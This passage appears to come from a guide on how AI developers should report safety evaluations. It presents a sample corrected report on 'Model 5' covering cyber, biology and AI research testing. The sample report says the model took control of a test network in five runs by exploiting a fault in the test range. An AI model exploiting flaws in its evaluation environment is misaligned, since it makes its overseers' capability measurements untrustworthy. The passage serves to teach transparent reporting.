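The developer can't correct the report by changing the wording alone, because the original conclusion was its reason for applying only the standard safeguards. It has to decide again how to treat the model. If it chooses to be cautious, the corrected report could read:

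> We ran our network-attack test on the release version of Model 5 on September 2 and 3, with safeguards off. The model failed in 20 of 25 runs. In the other five, it took control of the network through a fault in our test. If we count those five as successes, a success rate of up to 38% on this range remains possible at 95% confidence. We cannot rule out High cyber capability, so we are treating the model as High as a precaution. We will repair the range and repeat the test by October 31. We have not tested Model 5's biological capabilities. Model 4 scored 41% on our biology questions on January 8, below our 50% threshold, but Model 5 is more capable in general, so we do not treat that result as current. We are applying our High safeguards for biology until we have tested Model 5. We did not run the AI research test that we reported in January, because we are replacing its tasks, so we have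 no current conclusion about Model 5's AI research skills. An outside evaluator read a description of our cyber test but did not test the model. Our contract allowed us to block the evaluator's statement, but we did not ask for any changes.
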